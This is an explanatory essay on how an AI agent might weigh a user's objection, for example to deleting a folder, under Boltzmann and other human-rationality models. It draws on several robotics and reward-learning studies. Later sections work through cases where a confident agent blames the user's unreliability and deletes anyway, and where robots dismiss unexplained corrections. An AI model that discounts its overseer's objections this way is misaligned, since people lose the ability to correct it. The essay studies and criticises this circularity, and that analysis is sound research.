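Δₜ′ is how far the agent's action at an earlier moment t′ fell short of the best available one. λ is the supervisor's sensitivity, and ρ sets how long past mistakes keep their influence. In the simulations ρ was 0.1, so a mistake lost nine-tenths of its influence at each step.

A single objection can be conclusive under this model, because the supervisor never stops a flawless agent. If the backup agent is sure that the deletion, if good, is also its best option, an objection lowers its confidence that the deletion is good from 99% to zero. No other model in this comparison gives an objection so much weight.

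The result changes sharply if good actions are slightly imperfect. Suppose that even a good deletion falls short of the ideal by a tenth of the stakes, perhaps because tonight would have been a better time, while a bad one falls short by the full stakes. For a single action with λ = 1, the Bayes factor of a stop is

K = (1 − exp(−u)) / (1 − exp(−u/10))

This gives 6.6 at u = 1 but only 1.6 at u = 10. Higher stakes weaken the objection here because the supervisor now reacts to small imperfections as well as large ones. In the Boltzmann model, higher stakes strengthen the objection.

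The agent has to know how sensitive the supervisor is. If it assumes λ = 20 when the true value is 1, it will weight a stop at u = 1 by a factor of 1.2 instead of 6.6. It will also treat her silence as overwhelming approval, with a factor of 66 million instead of 2.5.

Baur and colleagues tested an error of this size in a small grid world with a cliff. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and near-optimal behaviour scores 100, an agent that learned only from stops scored 84. When it assumed a supervisor twenty times as sensitive as the simulated one, it scored 29. With the same mistake, it still scored 100 if it also learned from comparisons, demonstrations and ratings. The simulated supervisors followed the hazard model, so these tests show how well the method works with a wrong λ, but not whether people stop robots in this way.

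### People who don't plan all the way

The standard Boltzmann model of sequential behaviour assumes that a person knows the long-run value of every option and errs only when choosing one. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) placed the error in the planning instead. Their simulated person searches a limited number of possible situations, guided by a rough estimate of how far each is from her goal. She carries out the partial plan she finds, then plans again when it runs out. The length of each search varies at random, with very short and very long searches unlikely, and the search itself is noisy.

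Such a person can fail completely at something she wants. In a maze with three gems, locked doors and keys that work only once, she may use her key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem and get stuck. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed this scene to observers. As soon as the first door opened, the observers recognised that she wanted the red gem. A Boltzmann model's estimate of her goal shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one she could still reach without a key.

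Alanqary and colleagues distinguish three sources of mistakes. A person may plan badly, confuse her goal with a similar one, as when someone spells "paer" for "pear", or slip while carrying out a good plan. In their model, slips happen at a fixed rate, and 5% fit best. When there are two options, a 10% lapse rate also produces errors 5% of the time, which gives an objection a factor of 19. This is weak evidence for that factor, though, because 5% was the lowest of the three rates they tried, and they fitted it to observers' guesses, not to people's own slips.

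How much an objection counts depends on how the action looks at first glance. Suppose that only half the time does the user look far enough ahead to discover whether she will need the folder, and that otherwise she goes by her first impression. She also slips 5% of the time.

- If the deletion looks costly at first, because it slows her computer, she stops 95% of bad deletions and 50% of good ones. Her objection has a Bayes factor of 1.9.
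- If it looks harmless, she stops 50% of bad deletions and 5% of good ones, and the factor is 10.

The same person with the same habits can thus give an objection that is nearly worthless or quite strong. An agent that uses this model needs to know what she can see easily, how far she tends to look ahead and what rules of thumb she uses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that a wrong guess about the rules of thumb can make the agent much less accurate. In a block-stacking task with five possible goals, their method ranked the right goal first in 87% of cases when it assumed the correct rule, but in 43% when the simulated planner used a cruder rule than it assumed. They attribute part of the drop to the cruder planner's more random behaviour.

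Most of the evidence concerns how people interpret others, and none of the participants in the studies described here was supervising anything. In a pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the guesses of eight observers correlated at 0.89 with the bounded-planning model and at 0.51 with a Boltzmann model. Alanqary and colleagues' model correlated at 0.87 with the guesses of 18 observers in a maze task and at 0.86 with those of 27 observers in a block-stacking task. The Boltzmann model did slightly better than theirs on mazes where the only mistakes were slips, and it also did well with planning errors that took only a step or two to undo. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on the behaviour of five people. Three-quarters of the way through each attempt, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the maze task and 73% in the block-stacking task.

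A model of limited planning can still use a temperature. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models a person as estimating the value of her options through a limited search, then applies the Boltzmann rule to those estimates. An agent using this version would need both β and a model of what the search would have found.

### When a mistake is a habit

All these models treat a person's mistakes as independent, even when she faces the same decision twice. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter with three routes to work who takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If we know she wants to reach the office quickly, the ordinary Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's choice as independent.

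Their alternative applies the Boltzmann rule to whole policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation, and a person follows policy π with probability

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. A starting distribution over policies, with a parameter α, determines how consistent people are. At a low α, most policies nearly always choose the same action in the same situation. Each action the agent sees changes its estimate of which policy the person follows, so after four days on route A it expects a fifth.

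For a single choice between "stop" and "allow" at βu = 1, with the α of 0.2 that Laidlaw and Dragan used, a first objection has a Bayes factor of 2.0. A second objection to the same deletion multiplies this by only 1.1, since someone who stopped it once would probably stop it again whether or not the objection was right. Under the ordinary Boltzmann model, each objection has a Bayes factor of 2.7, so two have a combined factor of 7.4.

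Serious mistakes are also much more common in this model. At high stakes, the chance that a person stops a good action is roughly α/(βu), so it falls in inverse proportion to the stakes rather than exponentially. At βu = 10, the first objection has a factor of 44, compared with 22,000 in the Boltzmann model. After that objection, the backup agent would still be 69% confident in the deletion. A few people who habitually stop actions are enough to weaken the evidence.

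Laidlaw and Dragan tested the policy model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted the players' next moves no better than chance in all three kitchens. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings of other people playing, and it adapted to each player within a game of less than three minutes. A robot that used the policy model was also a better partner, although it was tested with a simulated human.

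Making these predictions requires knowing what the players want, which is clear in a cooking game. An agent weighing an objection lacks that information. If the reward is uncertain, four days on route A may reflect the commuter's habit or her liking for the view, and repeated objections to a deletion are just as ambiguous. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward learning too, but left that to future work.

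## Can a person's temperature be measured?

An agent could estimate how often a user errs by counting her mistakes, but it can't recognise a mistake without knowing what she wanted. Her choices alone don't reveal both her error rate and her goals. Researchers therefore fix part of the answer in advance, and the β they obtain depends on what they fix.

### Choices reveal only a product

In the Boltzmann rule, β and the reward appear only multiplied together, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged:

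exp(2β × r/2) = exp(βr)

Suppose the user allows 88% of a certain kind of deletion, which corresponds to a βu of 2. Each deletion could be worth 1 unit to her with a β of 2, or 4 units with a β of 0.5. She would behave identically in both cases, so the agent couldn't tell them apart by watching her for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this kind of rescaling unproblematic because it doesn't change which options a person prefers. It also doesn't affect how an agent weighs a single objection, since with equal stakes the Bayes factor is exp(βu), which depends only on the product of β and u.

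Problems arise when a designer takes the two factors from different sources. Suppose the designer sets a prior in which no deletion can help or harm the user by more than 1 unit, then uses a β of 2 from a published experiment. Together, these values cap the Bayes factor of every objection at 7.4. But the experiment may have used a different scale, in which case the cap is meaningless. For the same reason, an agent can't tell from choices alone whether one user is more careful than another or cares more about her files.

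Money could supply a common scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2026) studies a planner that pays households to shift their electricity use and learns from their choices what each shift costs them. The choice rule adds the payment to the private cost, so if payments differed between options, β per euro could be estimated from how much an extra euro changed people's choices. However, the paper assumes β is known and sets it to 1. Its algorithm also collects preferences only while payments are zero or the same for every option, so the payments can't affect the choice.

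*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) estimates reward and rationality together from people's comparisons of a language model's answers. A score that plays the role of β varies with context, such as a person's age. The designer chooses one part of the score, which stays fixed, and the algorithm learns the other. Liu and colleagues explain that without the fixed part, the data couldn't separate the score from the reward. Their proof that the method converges also requires a starting guess close to the true values.

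Liu and colleagues' model gives everyone the same reward function, so it can represent a difference in what two groups want only as a difference in rationality. They interpret a score of zero or below as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour, but a group that consistently wants the opposite of the majority could receive such a score without making any mistakes.

### Why simplicity doesn't separate values from errors

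A negative score raises a deeper problem than scale, because reversing the signs of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged. A person who usually gets what she wants therefore behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and usually fails. The Boltzmann model avoids this ambiguity by assuming that β is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without such an assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all her skills and biases. An observer who knows her behaviour perfectly still knows only the result, p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

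The usual remedy for having too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Several absurd explanations turn out to be about as simple as any explanation can be:

| The person is | Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero for everything | Produces her behaviour whatever the reward |
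| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Perfectly irrational | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

A program for any of these needs to be only slightly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. No correct explanation can be much shorter, because it has to reproduce the behaviour.

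How the backup agent should treat an objection depends on which of them is true. If the user is indifferent, her objection doesn't matter. If she is perfectly rational, the agent should always obey it, and if she is perfectly irrational, the agent should do the opposite of what she asks.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to distinguish a sensible explanation of behaviour from its opposite. For any planner p and reward R, the pair (−p, −R) reverses the reward and then reverses it back inside the planner, so it produces the same behaviour with a program that is barely longer. If a user stops a deletion, an agent that relies only on simplicity therefore can't tell whether the user wants to keep the folder or wants it gone and always says the opposite.

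They also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. The mirror-image result would hold even if the sensible explanation turned out to be simple.

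### Replies to the result

One reply is that simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. Their result applies to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as picking the largest number in a list or putting a minus sign in front of a reward.

The sensible explanation may well be simple relative to people's built-in understanding of other minds. But anyone who replies this way concedes the main point, because the observer would then be bringing that understanding to the data. Armstrong and Mindermann say much the same about how people read one another. They call the shared background "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

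Another objection is that the argument would also count against many scientific theories, since they too have rivals that fit the same data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, discusses two physical theories that always make the same predictions. No data can change their relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice, because either theory will do for making predictions. An agent that acts on someone's behalf needs more than predictions, because two explanations of a user's behaviour can make the same predictions about everything she will ever do and still differ on whether deleting her folder would help her.

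The result limits what behaviour can show without assumptions, and every practical method makes some. The Boltzmann model assumes that a person is more likely to choose what is better for her, which excludes the perfectly irrational explanation and the mirror image of a sensible one. It also excludes the explanation that she is indifferent, unless she chooses at random. It doesn't exclude the perfectly rational explanation, in which β is very high and the reward is for whatever she does. To exclude that, a designer must also restrict the reward hypotheses, for example by assuming that nearly identical folders are worth about the same to her, so that inconsistent choices must include mistakes. These are also normative assumptions, and they are reasonable for most people most of the time, but the agent can't confirm them by observing behaviour.

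### Tasks with known answers

An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by using a calibration task, in which people try to maximize a known reward, such as points for stepping on red tiles. Because the experimenter knows the best choice, any other choice counts as an error.

Ghosal and colleagues then pick the β that makes the person's choices most probable. If she made choices c₁ to cₙ under the known reward r′, this β maximises the log-likelihood

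ℓ(β) = Σᵢ [ β r′(cᵢ) − ln Σ_c exp(β r′(c)) ]

The second sum runs over all the options she had each time. Setting the derivative to zero shows that, at the best β, the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward she earned. The function has a single peak unless all her options were worth the same, so a computer can find the best β easily.

With two options and equal stakes u, the answer has a closed form. If she errs k times in n tasks,

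β = (1/u) ln((n − k)/k)

The Bayes factor of an objection at the same stakes is then the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

| Errors in 20 tasks | Fitted βu | Bayes factor of an objection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite |
| 1 | 2.9 | 19 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

One extra error in 20 tasks can more than halve the weight an agent gives to a user's objections. If she makes no errors, the agent will treat her objections as infallible, although someone who errs 12% of the time has an 8% chance of getting all 20 tasks right. An agent that starts 99% confident should change its decision only if the user errs less than 1% of the time. To show this with 95% confidence, she would need to complete 299 tasks without an error. A designer could use fewer tasks by measuring β on small decisions and extrapolating to large ones, but models that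 give similar predictions for small decisions can give very different predictions for large ones.

### What fitting β achieved

Ghosal and colleagues tested calibration mainly in simulation. Their simulated people moved around a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. The agent first collected five pieces of feedback on each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards and used them to fit β. It then tried to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the default β of 1 and one that knew the true value.

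When the simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, the agent estimated β with an average error of about 0.05 for each kind of feedback, including stops. When their choices were very noisy, it inferred the reward much better than the agent that assumed the default β of 1, and about as well as the agent that knew β. The default of 1 has no special meaning. All the candidate rewards in these experiments had the same overall size, and a different size would have made 1 a better or worse guess.

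The results were less consistent when the simulated people had systematic biases:

| Bias | Effect of fitting β on what the agent learned from demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Myopia | Improved |
| Attention to the most intense moment | Improved |
| Optimism or pessimism about chance events | No improvement |

For someone with both myopia and a focus on intense moments, fitting β cut the regret from 0.37 to 0.11, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than random behaviour. An agent with the correct model of both biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting this one parameter can therefore remove much of the regret caused by a bias that the Boltzmann model doesn't describe.

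To find out why optimism was different, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β separately for each reward the simulated person might have. For a myopic person, it was nearly the same for every reward, so a value measured on one task was useful on another. For an optimistic person, it varied much more, even though her bias was the same throughout. With extreme myopia, the best-fitting β hardly varied, but the agent still couldn't identify the right reward because many rewards explained the person's behaviour equally well.

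The results were weaker for stops, which are the most relevant to objections. When a simulated myopic person stopped a robot, fitting β gave only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement over the default.

In the study with human participants, seven people each gave feedback on five known rewards. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of the rewards and tested the agent on the fifth, then repeated this for each reward. The improvement was statistically significant for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the agent chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so they provide less evidence than 35 independent trials would. The results still suggest that a β measured on one assigned reward can be useful for another when the task is otherwise the same.

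### Is it safer to guess low?

Calibration takes time, and many designers will have to guess. Ghosal and colleagues advise guessing low, and further simulations support this advice. With myopic demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought performance closer to that of the fitted value, while raising it to 5 made performance worse.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present QVIRL, a method that infers rewards from demonstrations and estimates the uncertainty in its inferences. In August 2026 they reported a test of how much a wrong β harms its performance. They simulated experts at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and trained QVIRL on each expert with each of the four values of β. They repeated this 30 times with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, then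 compared the probability QVIRL gave to the best action with the probability the expert gave it.

With few demonstrations, the method did best when it assumed a noisier expert than the real one. With more data, the best assumption depended more on the expert's actual rationality, though slightly underestimating it still seemed better than overestimating it. This is surprising, because an exact Bayesian learner with the right prior should on average predict best with the true β. The advantage of underestimating may come from the method's approximations or from the test's scoring. In the main experiments, Bajgar and colleagues gave the method the β that had generated the demonstrations, and they leave estimating β to future work.

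Part of the theoretical case for guessing low rests on Ghosal and colleagues' claim that an infallible person's true reward is a best-fitting explanation at any assumed β, which doesn't hold in general. Suppose she stops a deletion that would harm her by 1 unit, and the agent thinks the harm might instead be 3 units. At a β of 1, the model gives her stop a probability of 73% if the harm is 1 unit and 95% if it is 3, so the larger harm fits better. The agent correctly concludes that the deletion is bad, but it can overestimate how bad. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, underestimating β also made the inferred reward numerically less accurate, although the agent's behaviour was barely worse.

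They also argue that a low β keeps an agent from becoming overconfident. Starting from a uniform prior, a higher β concentrates the agent's beliefs more after each piece of feedback. The effect can reverse for the backup agent. At a βu of 5, one objection raises its belief that the deletion is bad from 1% to about 60%, leaving it very unsure. If the designer halves βu to 2.5, the same objection raises that belief to only 11%, so the agent stays more confident that the deletion isn't bad.

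### When guessing low silences objections

Whether that matters depends on how justified the agent's initial confidence was. The next table gives original calculations for an agent that believes 99% of its proposed deletions are good, with equal stakes u. Losses are averaged per proposed deletion and measured relative to an agent that knows both the true β and the true share of bad deletions.

| True βu | Assumed βu | What the agent does after a stop | Loss if 1% of deletions are bad | Loss if 10% are bad |
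|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | Deletes anyway | 0.003u | 0.093u |
| 2.5 | 5 | Leaves the folder alone | 0.066u | 0 |

If the agent's confidence is justified, guessing low does about one-twentieth as much harm as guessing high. An agent that guesses high takes too many objections seriously, and because few deletions are bad, it mostly gives up good deletions. But if ten times as many deletions are bad as the agent believes, guessing low becomes harmful, and guessing high does no harm because it happens to offset the agent's overconfidence. Guessing low therefore protects people from their own slips but gives them less protection from the agent's mistakes.

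The conflict disappears in several common situations. An agent that starts at even odds and faces equal stakes will stop after one objection at any positive β. If its confidence comes entirely from the same person's approvals, lowering β for all her feedback weakens the approvals and the objection in the same proportion, so the decision stays the same. An agent that is 99% confident needs a Bayes factor of 1.65 to change its decision if a mistaken deletion would do 60 times as much harm as a good one does good, and an objection easily exceeds that at either value of β. A designer can also avoid the conflict by lowering β for feedback that is hard to give, such as demonstrations, but not for stops.

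The conflict is most serious when the agent's confidence is unchecked and comes from something other than the user, such as a strong prior or data about other people. In that case a low β isn't a cautious default, and a designer who is unsure about both the user and the agent can't resolve the conflict by adjusting β alone. The agent could try to estimate β during the dispute, but it would be judging the user's reliability by whether she agrees with the agent.

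### From known answers to disputes about values

Calibration measures how well someone pursues a goal that an experimenter has given her. But when she objects to a deletion, the disagreement may be about the goal itself. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward into a person's head. They note that similar calibration has worked well for people using a driving simulator but may be difficult elsewhere.

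Their human study can't show whether a β measured this way applies to disagreements about values, because every reward in it was assigned and displayed on the screen. Bajgar and colleagues' sensitivity test can't show this either, because it used simulated experts.

The β measured in the human study could underestimate or overestimate how reliably the same person can say that she wants to keep a folder. The marker moved six times a second and kept sliding if a participant didn't press a key, so a low β would reflect slow reactions as much as poor judgement, and would underestimate her reliability about the folder. But the screen listed the value of each colour, so participants never had to work out what they wanted. Someone who seldom errs on that task may be much less reliable when she has to decide whether she will miss a folder in five years.

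Calibration also leaves the scale problem unsolved. If it gives a β of 2 per point, the agent still has to know how many points the folder is worth before it can weigh an objection. A designer could ask how much the user would pay to keep the folder and convert that amount into points, but would then have to assume that she treats points, money and old photographs with the same care. That assumption is risky, because in the simulations with optimism the best-fitting β changed from one reward to another even though the person's bias didn't.

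For some disagreements, an agent can use calibration tasks that closely resemble the real decision. The backup agent could ask the user about deleting folders that it knows are exact duplicates and folders that she has marked as important. It could then estimate separately how often she stops good deletions and how often she stops bad ones. But these are the easy cases, because the agent knows the answers. People probably make more mistakes about folders whose value is unclear, so an agent that calibrated only on duplicates might give too much weight to her objections elsewhere.

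When the disagreement is purely about values, there may be no independent answer to score the objection against. The agent could wait to see whether the user later deletes the folder herself, or ask her again after she has had time to think, but her later response isn't a fixed standard either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people described their values differently depending on the order of the questions, and others in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. To count the earlier answer as the error, someone has to decide that the later one reflects what the person really wants, and they can't decide that by measuring β.

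## What does an agent conclude when it doubts both the human and itself?

An agent that can't measure a user's β in advance can assign probabilities to several values of β as well as to its reward hypotheses, and revise both whenever she makes a choice. A surprising objection can then mean that the action is bad or that the user is unreliable, and an agent that is already confident in the action will mostly attribute the objection to the user's unreliability.

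### Two explanations for one objection

The agent keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), where θ is a reward hypothesis. After the person makes a choice c, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(c | θ, β) b(θ, β)

Suppose the backup agent is again 99% sure that a deletion is good, with equal stakes. It now thinks the user is equally likely to be competent, with a βu of 5, or random, with a βu of 0. She says stop, and the update gives:

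| Deletion | User | Probability before | Chance of a stop | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Random | 49.5% | 50% | 95.8% |
| Good | Competent | 49.5% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Bad | Competent | 0.5% | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| Bad | Random | 0.5% | 50% | 1.0% |

The agent is now about 97% sure that the user responds at random and still 97% sure that the deletion is good. If it had known she was competent, the same objection would have lowered its confidence in the deletion to 40%.

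For a single objection, only the user's average error rate matters. The agent considers it equally likely that the user errs 50% of the time or 0.7% of the time, so it expects an error rate of about 25%. Her objection therefore has a Bayes factor of 2.9, compared with 148 for a competent user. If the agent instead used the average βu of 2.5, it would get a Bayes factor of 12, about four times what its beliefs justify.

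A slight doubt about the user's competence is enough to remove her influence. To overturn a 99% belief, her error rate must still be no higher than 1%, and even a competent user errs 0.7% of the time. The agent would therefore have to be at least 99.3% sure that she is competent before a single "stop" could change its decision.

### How confidence decides who gets the blame

How much an objection damages the user's credibility depends on the agent's initial confidence in the deletion. The next table varies that confidence and keeps the odds even between a competent user and a random one.

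| Deletion good, before | User random, after she objects | Deletion good, after | Deletion good, after, if she is known to be competent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 83% | 75% | 6% |
| 99% | 97% | 97% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

An agent that thinks its action is equally likely to be right or wrong learns nothing about the user's reliability from an objection, because it expects a competent user to object half the time, just as a user answering at random would. If the agent is nearly certain that its action is right, it treats the same objection as strong evidence that the user is unreliable.

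The agent is reasoning correctly from its beliefs. If half of all users really did press buttons at random and 99% of proposed deletions were good, then 97% of the deletions that users stopped would be good, and the agent would be right to want to go ahead. But if the 99% is wrong, the agent uses its mistaken confidence to judge the person who could have corrected it. Calibration tasks avoid this circularity.

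This conclusion also affects other decisions. Suppose the agent next proposes to delete an unrelated folder, again with 99% confidence, and the user objects. Her objection has a Bayes factor of only 1.07. She can regain credibility by agreeing with the agent, because each time she approves a deletion it favours, the odds that she is competent roughly double. After the first dispute, it takes six approvals before the agent thinks she is more likely to be competent than random, and thirteen before a single objection could stop it. If she had never objected before, a single objection could stop it after eight approvals.

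### When repeating the objection helps

At the first folder, the user can also repeat herself. If she judges the deletion afresh each time, the agent's beliefs change like this:

| Objections | User random | Deletion good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 92% |
| 5 | 76% | 76% |
| 6 | 62% | 61% |
| 7 | 45% | 45% |

A user known to be competent would need to object only once. Here it takes seven objections, because the agent first has to become convinced that she isn't answering at random. Repeated objections eventually convince it, since a user answering at random would say stop seven times in a row only once in 128 tries.

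Repeated objections do not prove that a deletion is bad if the agent suspects a different kind of unreliability. Suppose it thinks the user is either competent or someone who objects to everything. Someone who objects to everything would object as steadily as a competent user facing a bad deletion, and the agent initially thought a bad deletion was very unlikely. Its confidence in the deletion therefore never falls below 98%, however often she objects. If she approved even one other deletion, the agent could conclude that she is competent, because a person who objects to everything would not have approved it.

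The same user, saying the same word about the same folder, can therefore stop the agent after one objection, after seven, or never, depending on which human types the designer listed and the probabilities assigned to them.

### When a sensible person looks random

Bajgar and colleagues note that most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards still require the designer to choose β. Some roboticists have let the robot infer β, and they were mainly concerned about gaps in the robot's own model.

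Suppose the backup agent's reward hypotheses involve only the size and age of a folder. The user wants to keep the half of her folders that she shares with a colleague, and she never makes a mistake. If sharing has nothing to do with size or age, no weighting of those two features will predict which deletions she stops. Her choices look random to the agent, and the best-fitting β is close to zero. Asking her more often would only make the agent more certain that she chooses at random.

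Bobu and colleagues designed their method for learning from demonstrations and physical corrections to address this problem. They treat a low β under every hypothesis as a sign that the robot's hypotheses are missing something, and call β the robot's "situational confidence". They fix the overall size of the reward weights so that values of β are comparable between hypotheses.

They tested the idea on 12 people who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf down to a table, past a laptop. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features: smooth and efficient motion, distance from the table, and distance from the laptop. It combined each weighting with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.

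| What people tried to do | In the robot's model? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right objective with a high β, for 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | No clear objective, and the lowest values of β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, a confident but wrong belief that the laptop mattered |
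| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Nothing clear from one demonstration, but the right objective from all 12 |

Two of these results show how β can mislead. When people kept the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot became highly confident in a wrong explanation. When people tried to stay close to the table, they looked less rational than they were. The designers had defined closeness as the sum of distances along the whole path, so the ideal path drops straight to the table and then runs along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which is a natural way to follow the instructions.

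A low β can thus come from a person's mistakes, a missing feature, or a poor description of a feature the robot does have. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the hypotheses from a failure of the Boltzmann model. They also warn that a robot with a very flexible set of hypotheses will nearly always find one that fits a single input, so it needs many varied inputs to notice that no hypothesis fits them all.

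A single β also hides which part of a task the person neglected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give every feature its own coefficient:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ)

Here φᵢ is how much of feature i the path contains, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how consistently she attends to it. In their example, someone shows a robot how to carry coffee and concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ near zero) or wasn't attending to it (βᵢ near zero), because the product is near zero in both cases. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, so Merker and colleagues have the robot tell her which feature it is unsure about and request new demonstrations.

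### How a robot judges a push

Corrections during a task need a faster method, because the robot has to react while a person is still pushing it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* describes a person who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot does not represent distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's height above the table. If the robot learns from every push, it concludes that she wants the arm closer to the table and moves it there.

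The paper's solution is to ask how efficient the push was. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot works out the gentlest push u* that would have changed the features it knows about by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In this 2020 version of the formula, k is the number of directions in which the person can push and λ is the penalty on effort. The more force the person seems to have wasted, the lower the estimate of β. For example, if a change in height needed 3 units of force and she used 3.2, the estimate is about 13 times as high as if she had used 5. A robot whose model includes only height will rate a mostly sideways push as very wasteful, although the push may have been the best way to move the arm away from her.

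The robot then converts β into a probability w that some hypothesis in its model explains the push. To learn this conversion, the researchers collected pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain. Those pushes had significantly higher values of β than the rest (p = 0.0017). The robot updates its weights by

θ′ = θ − α w (change in the features)

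where α is the size of the learning step. If w is 1, the robot learns as much from the push as earlier methods did, and if w is 0 it learns nothing.

Both papers report the same user study, in which 12 people with no experience of the robot corrected it as it carried a cup. In two of the four tasks it held the cup too high, and in the other two at the wrong angle. Within each pair, the robot's model included the relevant feature for one task but not for the other. Each person worked with both a robot that learned from every push and one that estimated β.

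When the robot had the relevant feature, the two methods performed about equally well. When it lacked the feature, estimating β brought the robot's motion significantly closer to the target (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with this method (p = 0.0046). But they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted.

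Those ratings fit what the method can do. A robot whose model leaves out the angle of a cup can't learn to keep the cup upright, whatever value of β it estimates. The robot that estimated β did better because it picked up fewer new faults while people tried to fix the old one. The study had just 12 participants, ten of them with technical backgrounds, and the experimenters chose the goals, so it shows only that the method limits damage in simple tasks of this kind.

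### Not learning from a correction and not obeying it

Bobu and colleagues want the robot to avoid learning the wrong lesson, which is a good reason to be careful with a correction it doesn't understand, but not to disregard what the person is asking for at that moment. The robot arm gives way when someone pushes it, so the push moves the arm even if w is zero. But without learning, the arm then returns to its original path, and the person has to push again.

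The backup agent could also separate obeying from learning. When the user objects to the deletion of a shared folder, it could keep that folder and leave its beliefs about other folders unchanged, which would avoid a false lesson about size or age. An agent that simply maximises expected reward can't do this, because an objection affects its actions only by changing its beliefs, so if it learns nothing from the objection, it still deletes the folder.

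Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot handling an object together with a person might stop and ask for clarification if β is low under every hypothesis. In assistive tasks, where the person corrects the robot from time to time, they suggest that it may be appropriate for the robot to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. They also note that when all the probability is on β = 0, "the robot ignores the human input".

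Carrying on with the original plan is reasonable if the push was probably an accident and the plan is harmless. It is riskier when the person is correcting something the robot's designers forgot. A low β is then evidence that the robot doesn't understand the situation, which makes its original plan less trustworthy too. The robot can't draw that inference from the update formula, because the formula compares the person's input only with hypotheses the robot already has.

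### The opposite effect in predicting where people walk

The idea of treating β as confidence came from research on collision avoidance, where low confidence makes a robot more careful. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) considered a small drone flying through a room where a woman is walking. The drone assumes that she is heading more or less directly for a known place, with Boltzmann errors. If she walks around a coffee spill that isn't in the drone's model, her path looks irrational. Fisac and colleagues argue that β then measures how well the model fits her behaviour, regardless of how rational she is, and call it "model confidence".

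The drone updates its probabilities over about ten values of β each time it observes her move. Between observations it spreads these probabilities out slightly, so that older behaviour counts for less and confidence can recover. A low β spreads out its predictions of her future position, so the drone leaves her more room to keep the estimated chance of a collision at or below 1%.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with drones that used a fixed β of 0.05 or 10:

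| Situation | Result of estimating β |
|---|---|
| The drone knew the goal and there were no obstacles | About as safe and fast as either fixed value |
| People avoided a spill unknown to the drone | Greater distance from people, and faster flights |
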